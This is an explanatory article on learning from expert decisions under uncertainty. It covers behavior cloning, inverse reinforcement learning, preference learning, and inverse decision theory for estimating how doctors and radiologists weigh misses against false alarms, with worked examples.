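# Learning from expert decisions made under uncertainty: what can be recovered and where transfer fails

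## What is in a record of expert decisions, and how can a machine learn from it?

Learning from expert decisions is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from data on how skilled people acted. Engineers use it when they can neither write down the rules of a task nor state its goal as a number to maximize, but have people who do the task well. Its other names include imitation learning, learning from demonstration and apprenticeship learning. In 2025 and 2026, engineers use it to train robots, plan routes, predict traffic and shape how language models answer.

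In this field, an "expert" is the person whose decisions the machine learns from, whether or not those decisions were right. The machine usually learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation.

An emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient with chest pain for a heart attack, but the patient's medical records and test results do not settle whether he is having one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses this example, which is useful because the doctor can make only two kinds of error. She can treat a patient who is not having a heart attack (a false alarm) or fail to treat one who is (a miss).

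The posterior probability, written q(x), is the probability that the patient is having a heart attack given the evidence x in front of the doctor. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients who arrive with this kind of pain are having a heart attack. A certain change on the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, appears in 30 of those 50 and in 70 of the other 950. Before anyone looks at the trace, the probability of a heart attack is 0.05. If the trace shows the change, the patient is one of 100 with that result, 30 of whom are having a heart attack, so q(x) = 0.30. An ideal reader of the evidence would arrive at this probability, but the doctor may not.

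### What produces the recorded decision

The hospital database has one line per patient, with the patient's data followed by "treated" or "not treated". Five things contributed to that last entry.

Her decision depends first on what she saw, which may include things the record omits. It also depends on what she believed when she decided, both about the probability of a heart attack and about what treatment would do for him. How well she read the evidence is a separate factor, which concerns how close her belief was to q(x). She notices the change on the trace and raises her probability to 0.30, while a colleague who overlooks it stays at 0.05.

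Her decision also depended on how bad she considered each mistake. Suppose she and her colleague both consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. Laidlaw and Russell express this weighting as a single number, the loss parameter c, which is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses. For these doctors c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the loss from a miss is 0.9 on the same scale. At her belief of 0.30, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if she treats and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 if she doesn't, so she treats. At her colleague's belief of 0.05, the expected loss is 0.095 for treating and 0.045 for not treating, so the colleague sends the patient home. Someone who had only the database might wrongly conclude that the two doctors weigh the mistakes differently.

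The rest is chance. On another day, after another patient, she might have gone the other way on the same evidence.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) include part of this separation in their mathematical model. They represent a person as two rules applied in sequence, a "recognition policy" that turns observations into beliefs and a "decision policy" that turns beliefs into actions, either of which can be faulty. They say most earlier work assumed the demonstrator was ideal or close to it.

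Records differ in form from field to field. Roboticists often collect theirs by teleoperation. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes it, a person controls the robot, for instance with a joystick, while software stores the state of the scene and the person's command at each time step. The whole sequence from start to finish is called a trajectory. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) points out that some datasets contain the states without the actions, so the learning program has to work out what the expert did to get from one state to the next. The doctor's record is very simple, with one situation and one action per patient. It includes only her final choice, such as "treated", and omits any doubt she had about it.

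### Copying, inferring goals, and asking for comparisons

Behavior cloning uses the record as a set of worked examples and trains a policy to predict the expert's action. Write xᵢ for the data on patient i, aᵢ for what the doctor did, and π(a | x; θ) for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters θ gives to action a. Training searches for

θ* = argmax_θ Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

the parameters that make her recorded decisions, taken together, as probable as possible. The joint probability is a product with one factor per patient, provided the cases are independent, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is easier to compute with. If the policy gave probability 0.9 to what she did with some patient, that patient adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the sum. If it gave 0.1, he adds −2.30. The program starts from arbitrary parameters, draws a small random batch of cases, works out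 which change in the parameters would raise the sum for that batch, makes a small step that way, and repeats. For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, Santana uses the squared distance between the predicted and the actual action, and the program makes that as small as it can.

The output is a policy. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the database and the doctor treated 70 of them. Their part of the sum is 70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.7, so a clone that fits perfectly treats such patients with probability 0.7. The calculation is the same whether the 0.7 reflects her values, her reading of the traces or chance.

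A program can learn to predict a bad doctor's decisions as readily as a good one's, and only someone who wants to use the copy has to believe that the doctor was good. Accounts of what cloning assumes differ because they describe different stages. Santana writes that it assumes the expert acts optimally, while *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that joins the economics of choice to machine learning, says that it needs no such assumption. The method is old (ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, learned by mimicking a human driver) and is widely used in language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classes both the initial training of such a model on text and its later fine-tuning on example answers as behavior cloning, with the next fragment of text as the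 action.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the reasons for the expert's behavior, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call the "why", while cloning learns the "how". Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation, and finds by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from behavior presumed to be optimal.

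In the doctor's case, the algorithm might start by assuming that she considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, then compute what a doctor with those priorities would do for every patient in the record. That doctor would send home a patient with a probability of 0.20, since treating him has an expected loss of 0.20 and not treating him has one of 0.15. But the real doctor treated patients like that, so the algorithm increases the penalty for a miss and recomputes the decisions, repeating this until they fit the recorded ones as well as they can. Most algorithms of this kind alternate between adjusting the reward and computing the resulting behavior. In the driving example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), cloning learns to turn right at one particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features of the driver's route that explain the turn.

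This method outputs a reward function, which a second stage of planning or reinforcement learning has to turn into a policy. It also requires stronger assumptions. The doctor must be pursuing some goal reasonably consistently, and the analyst must know what she believed about the consequences of her actions. Analysts often assume that her beliefs equal the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Even then, several reward functions can fit the same decisions, so each algorithm adds some principle for choosing among them. The advantage is that one can apply the reward function to situations that never came up in the record. For this reason, developers of self-driving vehicles use the method to predict and guide trajectories in unfamiliar surroundings, and researchers applied it to 110 million trips in Google Maps to learn how travelers trade off factors such as traffic,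 distance and scenery. The Google Maps study is the largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of.

Preference-based learning changes the question put to the expert. Someone shows the doctor two plans for the same patient, say to treat at once or to repeat the blood test in three hours, and asks which is better. From many such answers a program fits a reward model r, which gives every plan a score. The standard recipe takes the probability that she prefers plan A to plan B to be

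1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and adjusts r until her actual choices are as probable as possible. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. A lead of one point in score corresponds to a 73 percent chance that she picks the higher-scoring plan, and a lead of three points to 95 percent.

The output is again a reward function, which engineers then use to train a policy, although one popular variant, direct preference optimization, adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. The method assumes that the doctor judges both plans by one standard and that her choices follow it, with fewer mistakes the more the plans differ in merit. She does not need to be able to carry out either plan. Sun and van der Schaar describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version for language models, as a standard way of training them. It is standard partly because people find it easier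 to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

### The noisily rational choice rule

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based learning both need some account of how a person with a goal sometimes acts against it. If one insisted that the doctor always took the best action, a single slip could rule out the reward function that explains all her other decisions. The usual account is the noisily rational choice rule, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

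P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · V(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b open to her, and V is the value of an option by her own lights. When decisions follow one another, V also has to include what she can expect from the later ones. The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all of the probability.

Take the doctor at a belief of 0.30. The value of treating is minus its expected cost, −0.07, and the value of not treating is −0.27. With β = 10 the two exponentials are exp(−0.7) = 0.497 and exp(−2.7) = 0.067, and the probability that she treats is 0.497 / (0.497 + 0.067) = 0.88. With two options only the difference in value matters, here 0.20, so the rule predicts frequent slips when the decision is close and rare ones when it is clear. The same calculation for other beliefs and other values of β gives these probabilities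 of treating:

| Her belief that it is a heart attack | β = 0 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (treating is clearly better) | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.12 (treating is barely better) | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.05 (not treating is better) | 50% | 38% | 8% |

The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of value. If the costs had been 1 and 9 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, β = 1 would have produced the 88 percent. Estimating β therefore requires a reward function of known scale as well as the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this point about the people who label training data. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same rule with two options and β set to 1.

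The exponential form can be derived in at least two ways. Economists assume that the doctor always takes the option that is best for her, but that small considerations, which she can see and the analyst cannot, shift the value of each option from case to case. If those shifts are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value), her choices follow the exponential rule exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives the rule for a person who settles for good enough. Of all the patterns of choice whose average reward is within a fixed distance of the best, the exponential rule assumes the least else about her. The same formula can therefore describe a precise doctor whose considerations the analyst sees only in part, or a somewhat careless doctor whose considerations he sees well.

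Jeon and colleagues also show that one rule can cover both demonstrations and comparisons, because they differ only in the set of options. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration is a choice from everything the expert could have done, which the analyst has to guess. For example, a doctor may have chosen only between treating and not treating, or she may also have been able to order a second blood test. A wrong guess can distort what the analyst infers about her values.

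The rule has critics, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of how people with limited time and attention choose. But it remains the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making and proposes letting β vary with how reliable each answer is likely to be.

### Three aims

Someone who trains a machine on the doctor's record might want it to predict her decisions, to match her results, or to do what she was trying to do. People easily confuse these goals because, for most patients, all three lead to the same action.

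The most modest goal is to predict what the expert would do with a new patient. The test is how often the machine's predictions match her decisions, including the mistaken ones.

A hospital would more likely care about results. Suppose that in 1,000 patients the doctor misses 5 heart attacks and treats 120 people needlessly. A policy with the same two totals does exactly as well as she does, however bad she considers each kind of mistake, even if it errs on different patients. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm with this aim. The algorithm searches for the expert's reward function and may never find it, but the policy it returns is meant to perform about as well as the expert when judged by that unknown function. It does this by matching the expert's average totals on everything the reward might depend on, which for the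 doctor means missed heart attacks and needless treatments.

A more ambitious goal is to do what the expert was trying to do, which means keeping her priorities and dropping her errors. Laidlaw and Russell give this as one reason to estimate c: if a decision-maker serves her own priorities badly, we may prefer to look for a rule that serves them better, rather than reproduce her decisions.

These aims can lead to different decisions, as the case of the colleague who overlooked the change on the trace shows. A good predictor of his behavior would predict "not treated". A policy that serves his priorities would treat the patient, because q(x) is 0.30 and he considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. A policy built to match his results could do either, as long as its totals match his.

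The methods do not correspond one-to-one with the aims. Cloning is made for prediction, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents inverse reinforcement learning as a way to predict what an expert would do in circumstances where nobody has yet seen the expert act. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish understanding behavior from both replicating actions and matching returns. Anyone who wants to act on the colleague's priorities needs that understanding, because "not treated" could equally have come from a doctor who read the trace correctly and minded false alarms far more.

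## Can we read off how an expert weighs one kind of mistake against another?

If an observer assumes that the doctor read the evidence perfectly, he can estimate her priorities from her decisions, since nothing else is left to explain them. This approach is called inverse decision theory because it reverses the usual problem of working out the best decision from probabilities and losses. The observer starts with the probabilities and the decisions, and infers the losses.

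### The threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability q of having a heart attack. If the doctor treats him, she makes a mistake only if he is healthy, so her expected loss is (1 − q)c. If she sends him home, she makes a mistake only if he is ill, so her expected loss is q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c).

Cancelling −qc from both sides leaves c ≤ q, so an ideal doctor treats the patients whose probability q is at least c and sends the others home. If she considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, c = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. For a patient at exactly 0.2, either choice has an expected loss of 0.16, so she could do either.

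It may seem odd that one number is enough, since a decision can turn out in four ways and each has its own cost. Suppose that sending a healthy patient home costs 0, treating a healthy patient costs 10, treating a heart attack costs 20 (the patient is still ill, and treatment has risks) and missing one costs 60. The doctor's decision doesn't change who is having a heart attack, so each of those patients costs at least 20 whatever she does. She controls only the extra cost of a mistake, which is 10 for a false alarm and 40 for a miss. This gives c = 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. In general,

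c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / ((C₁₀ − C₀₀) + (C₀₁ − C₁₁)),

where the first subscript is 1 if she treats and the second is 1 if the patient is having a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the expected cost under the original four numbers is always a fixed multiple of the expected loss under c, plus a constant that her decisions cannot affect. The same rule is therefore best under both. But c is only a ratio, so a doctor who finds both mistakes unbearable can have the same c as one who finds both trivial.

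To estimate c, the observer calculates q(x) for every patient in the record, sorts the patients by it and looks for the point where "not treated" changes to "treated". If the doctor sent home patients with q(x) of 0.08 and 0.17 and treated patients with q(x) of 0.22 and 0.31, her c is between 0.17 and 0.22, so she considers a miss between 3.5 and 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

### An early use in cancer screening

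The method grew out of work by statisticians and physicians in Houston who wanted to find the best treatment strategy for precancerous lesions of the cervix. They could estimate the accuracy of the tests but struggled to quantify losses that included both money and harm to patients. A widely accepted procedure already existed, so they looked for the losses that would make it the best choice.

In *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) assumed that a standard medical procedure was optimal and inferred what that implied about the losses involved. Women had a Pap smear, then a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification) if the smear was positive, then a biopsy if the colposcopy was positive, and were treated if the biopsy was positive. The researchers took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and a sample of 624 women.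 If the procedure is optimal, it must do at least as well as every alternative, and each comparison limits the values the losses can take. For example, treating women straight after a positive colposcopy would be better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy. Anyone who considers the standard procedure optimal must therefore put that loss at no less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy.

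Together, these limits implied a cost-to-benefit ratio of at least 0.0862. This ratio usually means the net harm of treating a healthy person divided by the net benefit of treating an ill one. If it does here, missing a lesion is at most about 11.6 times as bad as treating a healthy person, and c is at least 0.079.

The same group later reached conflicting conclusions about whether the procedure was optimal. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, found evidence that it was. Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, found that it was probably not optimal, and that a rule requiring a biopsy for every woman with a positive smear was better. If so, the bound of 0.0862 rests on a false assumption. For such cases, Davies and colleagues suggest another way to use the method: work out which losses would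 justify the procedure, then ask whether any reasonable person would assign those losses.

### Why clear cases reveal nothing

Each decision by an ideal doctor puts one limit on c. If she treats a patient, c is at most q(x), and if she sends him home, c is more than q(x). Treating a patient who is certainly having a heart attack therefore shows only that c is at most 1, and sending home one who certainly isn't shows only that c is more than 0. Both limits hold for every doctor who prefers right decisions to wrong ones.

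Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveler who may have a dangerous disease. If he tests negative on a test that is never wrong, nobody would quarantine him. If he has some symptoms and no test result, a person who cares most about public health might quarantine him, while a person who cares most about freedom of movement might not. An observer can therefore learn about the decision maker's priorities only from the second case.

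Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. When every case is clear, c is not identifiable. Every estimation method gets some value of c wrong by a wide margin at least half the time, however long the record. This goes against the intuition that people's preferences are easier to learn when those people know exactly what situation they are in.

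### How many decisions it takes

Suppose the observer wants to be within ε of the true c with probability at least 1 − δ. He succeeds if the record contains at least one patient between c and c + ε, whom the doctor treats, and at least one between c − ε and c, whom she sends home. Let p_c be the density of patients near the threshold, so that each of these two windows contains at least a share p_c ε of all patients. The chance that m patients all fall outside a given window is then at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−m p_c ε). If this is at most δ/2 for each window, the chance of failure is at most δ in total. Solving for m gives the bound that Laidlaw and Russell prove:

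m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

For 95 percent confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = 3.69. The number of decisions that is enough depends on the precision and on how common borderline patients are:

| Precision ε | p_c = 1 | p_c = 0.1 | No borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | 738 | no number suffices |
| 0.01 | 369 | 3,689 | no number suffices |

If c = 0.2, a density of 1 means that about 5 percent of patients have a probability between 0.15 and 0.20 and another 5 percent between 0.20 and 0.25. A density of 0.1 means about half a percent of patients in each range.

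Seventy-four decisions is a small record, but it gives only a coarse estimate. If c is between 0.15 and 0.25, the doctor could consider a miss anywhere from 3 to 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. For a doctor whose true c is 0.1, the same precision leaves a wider range, from 5.7 to 19 times. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that, for some problems, no method can succeed with fewer than ln(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions. That comes to 6 where the first formula gives 74, so a better analysis might lower the number needed, though it would still depend on borderline cases.

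An observer can predict a doctor's decisions very well without knowing c. If hardly any patients lie between 0.1 and 0.6, estimating c as 0.15 or as 0.55 leads to almost the same predictions. The difference between the estimates would matter if the doctor moved to a clinic where many patients fall in that range.

Laidlaw and Russell propose using estimates of c to test for discrimination. A hospital might worry that a doctor demands stronger evidence before treating patients without insurance. An observer can check this by estimating her c separately for insured and uninsured patients. If it is 0.2 for insured patients and 0.4 for uninsured patients, she is sending home uninsured patients whom she would have treated if they had been insured. Comparing how often she treats each group wouldn't settle the question, because the groups may differ in how ill they are.

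### Experts who ignore some of the evidence

So far the doctor has used all the evidence available to her. Laidlaw and Russell also consider an expert who uses only part of the evidence but makes the best possible decisions with it. For example, an emergency doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate.

If the observer knows this, he can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and look for the threshold in that probability. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, except that p_c is now the density of these cruder probabilities, which is zero in some cases. The colleague who overlooks the electrocardiogram gives all 1,000 patients with chest pain a probability of 0.05 and sends them all home. An observer who knows what the colleague overlooks can only ever learn that his c is more than 0.05, meaning that he considers a miss less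 than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An observer who wrongly believes that the colleague read the traces sees patients at 0.30 go untreated and concludes that he considers a miss at most 2.3 times as bad, when the true figure is nine.

When the observer doesn't know which evidence the expert ignores, he has to work that out from the same decisions. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the number that suffices becomes

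(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)) / p_c,

where d measures how varied the candidate rules are and α measures how abruptly the candidates can come apart as c changes. Because of the 1/ε² term, halving the error can take four times as many decisions, where it took twice as many before. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for some problems this faster growth is unavoidable. The news is better for experts who rely on a few measurements out of many, because d then grows only with the logarithm of the number available.

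Sometimes even unlimited data won't reveal how an expert weighs the two mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell construct an example with two measurements that are always either both positive or both negative. One expert looks only at the first measurement and acts when it is positive, which is the best rule for someone with c = 0.4. Another looks only at the second and acts when it is positive, which is the best rule for someone with c = 0.6. They make the same decision in every case, although the first considers a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm and the second considers a false alarm 1.5 times as bad as a miss. An observer could tell them apart only if the measurements sometimes disagreed. The theorem excludes situations like this by requiring α to be finite.

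We cannot identify c by assuming only that the expert's results are close to the best possible, without saying how she falls short. In a clinic with few borderline patients, a doctor who treats everyone above 0.4 loses very little even if the best threshold given her priorities is 0.6. Her decisions are nearly optimal for both values, so the record gives no evidence for one over the other. To recover c from imperfect decisions, the observer needs to know what kind of mistake the expert makes. More generally, an observer cannot separate goals from irrationality, however much behavior is recorded, without assuming something about one of them, and radiologists who differ in skill can look as if they differ in values.

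### What if the observer has the wrong probabilities?

The theorems assume that the observer knows the true q(x), but Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely the case in practice. The observer usually has to estimate q(x) from patients whose outcomes are known, which can take more data than estimating c. For one group of patients who look identical and have a true probability of 0.2, estimating that probability to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes about 246 known outcomes, in addition to the 74 decisions in the table.

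Any error in these probabilities also carries over into the estimate of c. Suppose the observer's model overestimates every borderline patient's probability by 0.05. A doctor with c = 0.2 will then appear to switch at 0.25, and the observer will conclude that she considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, rather than four times. Observing more decisions will make him more confident in the wrong answer. If the error affected only one group of patients, the doctor would appear to be discriminating.

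The doctor must also follow her own threshold without slips, unless the observer allows for them with the noisily rational choice rule. The values of her two options differ by exactly q − c, so the rule gives

P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − c))),

a smooth curve that passes through one half at q = c. The observer can then look for the probability at which she treats half of her patients. This works if her slips are equally likely in both directions when the case is balanced, but it does not correct for a systematic misreading of the evidence.

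Even a doctor who never slips may not minimize expected loss. According to prospect theory, a leading account of how people actually choose between risky options, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. If a doctor's c is 0.2, but she reacts to a probability of 0.1 as an ideal decision-maker would react to 0.2, she starts treating at 0.1. The observer concludes that she considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, when she considers it four times as bad.

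### When the expert has no single probability

A more basic problem arises if the doctor has no single probability in mind. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and of ambiguity when they are not. A doctor faces ambiguity when a patient has an unusual combination of symptoms on which the few studies disagree.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment about such choices. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they consider black less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they consider black more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. In each case, people prefer the bet whose odds are known.

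One way to model such a person is the worst-case rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The person considers a set of probability distributions plausible and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that set (*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, 2024).

Suppose the doctor thinks the probability of a heart attack is between 0.05 and 0.25, follows this rule and has c = 0.2. If she treats, the worst case is a probability of 0.05, and her expected loss is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If she doesn't treat, the worst case is a probability of 0.25, and her expected loss is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Treating has the smaller worst-case loss, so she treats.

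An observer who assumes that she believes the midpoint, 0.15, sees her treat the patient and concludes that c is at most 0.15, so that she considers a miss at least 0.85/0.15 = 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The true figure is 4. She followed her own rule correctly and the midpoint was a sensible guess, but he has mistaken her caution about the probability for a greater fear of missing a heart attack.

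In general, if her range runs from L to U, she treats when (1 − L)c ≤ U(1 − c), or c ≤ U/(1 + U − L). She therefore acts as if she held a single probability of U/(1 + U − L), which is 0.208 here. This is always closer to one half than the midpoint of her range, which the observer assumes, so he will think she minds misses more than she does when the condition is unlikely, and less than she does when it is likely. For example, if her range is 0.75 to 0.95, she acts as if the probability were 0.79, while he assumes 0.85.

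The reduction from four costs to one also fails under this rule. With the earlier costs of 0, 10, 20 and 60, even a treated heart attack costs more than a false alarm, so the worst case is 0.25 whichever option she considers, and she acts as if that were her belief. The cost she couldn't avoid dropped out of the comparison when she had a single probability, but under this rule it affects which probability is the worst one, so two doctors with the same range and the same c can make different decisions.

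### Inferring attitudes to ambiguity and risk

An observer might try to estimate the expert's attitude to ambiguity along with her priorities. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions about dividing tokens among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known one-third chance of paying out. Participants knew only that the chances for the other two added up to two thirds. Someone who disliked ambiguity could avoid it by putting equal amounts in those two accounts.

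The researchers fitted a model with a parameter α that sets how much weight a person gives to the worse of the two uncertain outcomes. A value of one half means no aversion to ambiguity, and the best-fitting values clustered just above it. However, this model fitted better for 42.9 percent of participants, while a rival model, in which people act on a single set of probabilities, fitted better for 44.8 percent. An observer who knows nothing else about an expert therefore has little reason to favor either model. The participants were dividing tokens in university laboratories, and doctors deciding about patients may behave differently.

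With this kind of data, even a perfect fit cannot separate how wide a person's range of beliefs is from how pessimistic she is about it. Suppose two uncertain outcomes have a combined probability of two thirds, and she gives a weight of 1/2 to the worse one and 1/6 to the better one. She may consider every split of the two thirds possible and lean three quarters of the way toward the worst. Or she may consider only chances between 1/6 and 1/2 possible for each outcome and judge entirely by the worst. Dembo and colleagues point out that both descriptions produce exactly the same choices.

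Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem, even when everyone knows the probabilities. In a single decision about treatment, c already includes the doctor's attitude to risk, since dread of the worst outcome makes a miss count for more. Over a series of decisions, attitude to risk can affect choices separately from c. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. Standard inverse reinforcement learning cannot represent this, because it assumes that the expert cares only about the average total reward.

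Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the expert maximizes the expected value of U(total reward), where the curve U describes her attitude to risk. They take the reward as given and infer U from her behavior. When the outcome of every action is certain, U doesn't affect her choices, so we can't infer it from them, just as we can't infer c from clear cases. When outcomes are uncertain, many different curves usually fit the same behavior, and some of them predict the wrong actions in a new environment. Observing the same expert in several environments rules out some of these curves. Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and U together.

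## Can an expert's values be told apart from skill and bias?

Two doctors in the same emergency department see similar patients, but one treats 12 percent of them and the other treats 9 percent. The doctor who treats more may be more afraid of missing an illness, worse at reading the evidence, or both.

Economists have often settled this question by assumption. In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) divided the variation in how often doctors order scans into differences between patients and differences in the doctors' tendency to test a given patient. This method assumes that all doctors are equally good at judging which patients need the scan most. Other researchers assume that doctors share the same values and differ only in skill. Either assumption determines in advance whether differences between doctors' decisions will appear to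 come from skill.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) lets both values and skill vary. Its final sample was 4,663,840 chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between October 1999 and September 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. The question in each case was whether the patient had pneumonia and needed antibiotics. The ordering physician shares in that decision, so the study measures each radiologist's effect on a joint result. The figures here are from the September 2021 working paper, and the article appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022.

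The study relies on two features of these hospitals. The first is that an X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same place and at similar times, chance largely determines who gets which radiologist. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Without it, a radiologist might diagnose pneumonia often just because they get sicker patients. Chan and colleagues checked the assignment using 77 recorded characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would get a diagnosis, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist was one who diagnosed often.

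The hospitals' records also show some of the mistakes. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis of pneumonia and then received one between 12 hours and 10 days later. They could not count false alarms in the same way, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics.

Radiologists varied widely in their diagnosis and miss rates. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise their chance of a missed diagnosis from 0.2 to 1.8 percent.

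If radiologists differed only in their values, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss the same number of cases or fewer. Suppose two radiologists rank the same X-rays in the same order, from most to least suspicious, and differ only in how suspicious an X-ray must be before they diagnose pneumonia. If one diagnoses 40 more patients than the other, she diagnoses everyone her colleague does, plus those 40. She misses one fewer case for each of the 40 who has pneumonia, so each extra diagnosis must reduce the number of misses by between 0 and 1 on average.

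Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, with about 29 additional misses for every 100 additional diagnoses. If all radiologists were equally skilled, this would imply that treating pneumonia with antibiotics makes patients more likely to come back with pneumonia.

In the full sample, the radiologists who diagnosed more had slightly sicker patients, which might explain why they also missed more cases. But in the 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, this difference nearly disappeared and the relationship between diagnoses and misses grew stronger, to 34 additional misses. The relationship also remained positive under all 1,024 combinations of control variables that the researchers tried.

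Comparing two radiologists' diagnoses does not always show which one is more skilled. In an invented example, three radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. Anna diagnoses pneumonia in 80 patients and misses 10 cases. Beth diagnoses it in 120 and misses 20. She must be less skilled than Anna, who would miss at most 10 cases if she lowered her threshold enough to diagnose 120 patients. Carol diagnoses it in 120 and misses 5. She could be as skilled as Anna but more afraid of missing cases, or she could be more or less skilled than Anna. We can't determine which from these numbers.

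In a draft from May 2021, Chan and colleagues wrote that skill and preferences could be "identified" in data of this kind. They changed this to "partially identified" in the September draft and kept that wording in the article published in 2022. They needed a model to estimate each radiologist's skill and values.

### A noisy signal and a threshold

In the model, each patient has a hidden severity v, which follows a standard normal distribution, and has pneumonia if v is above a cutoff v₀. The radiologist sees only a signal w from the X-ray, which is also standard normal. Her skill is the correlation ρ between w and v. If ρ = 1, she sees v exactly, and if ρ = 0, she learns nothing about v from the X-ray.

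She diagnoses pneumonia when her signal is above a threshold t, and the model assumes that she picks the best threshold for her own values. Given a signal w, the patient's severity has mean ρw and variance 1 − ρ², so the probability of pneumonia is

1 − Φ((v₀ − ρw) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. As in any decision between two kinds of mistake, she should act when this probability reaches her loss parameter c. Setting the two equal and solving for w gives

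t = (v₀ − √(1 − ρ²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c)) / ρ.

Her threshold therefore depends on how she weighs mistakes, through c, and on how well she reads X-rays, through ρ.

The researchers corrected the data in two ways. They excluded a third of the X-rays as unrelated to pneumonia, since some were ordered for problems such as a broken rib. They also estimated that 2.6 percent of the remaining patients without visible pneumonia developed it after the first visit, which no radiologist could have prevented.

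Skill averaged about 0.85 and ran from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists considered a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to c = 0.13. This ratio ran from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. The average ratio has a standard error of about 1.7, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere between 3.4 and 10.

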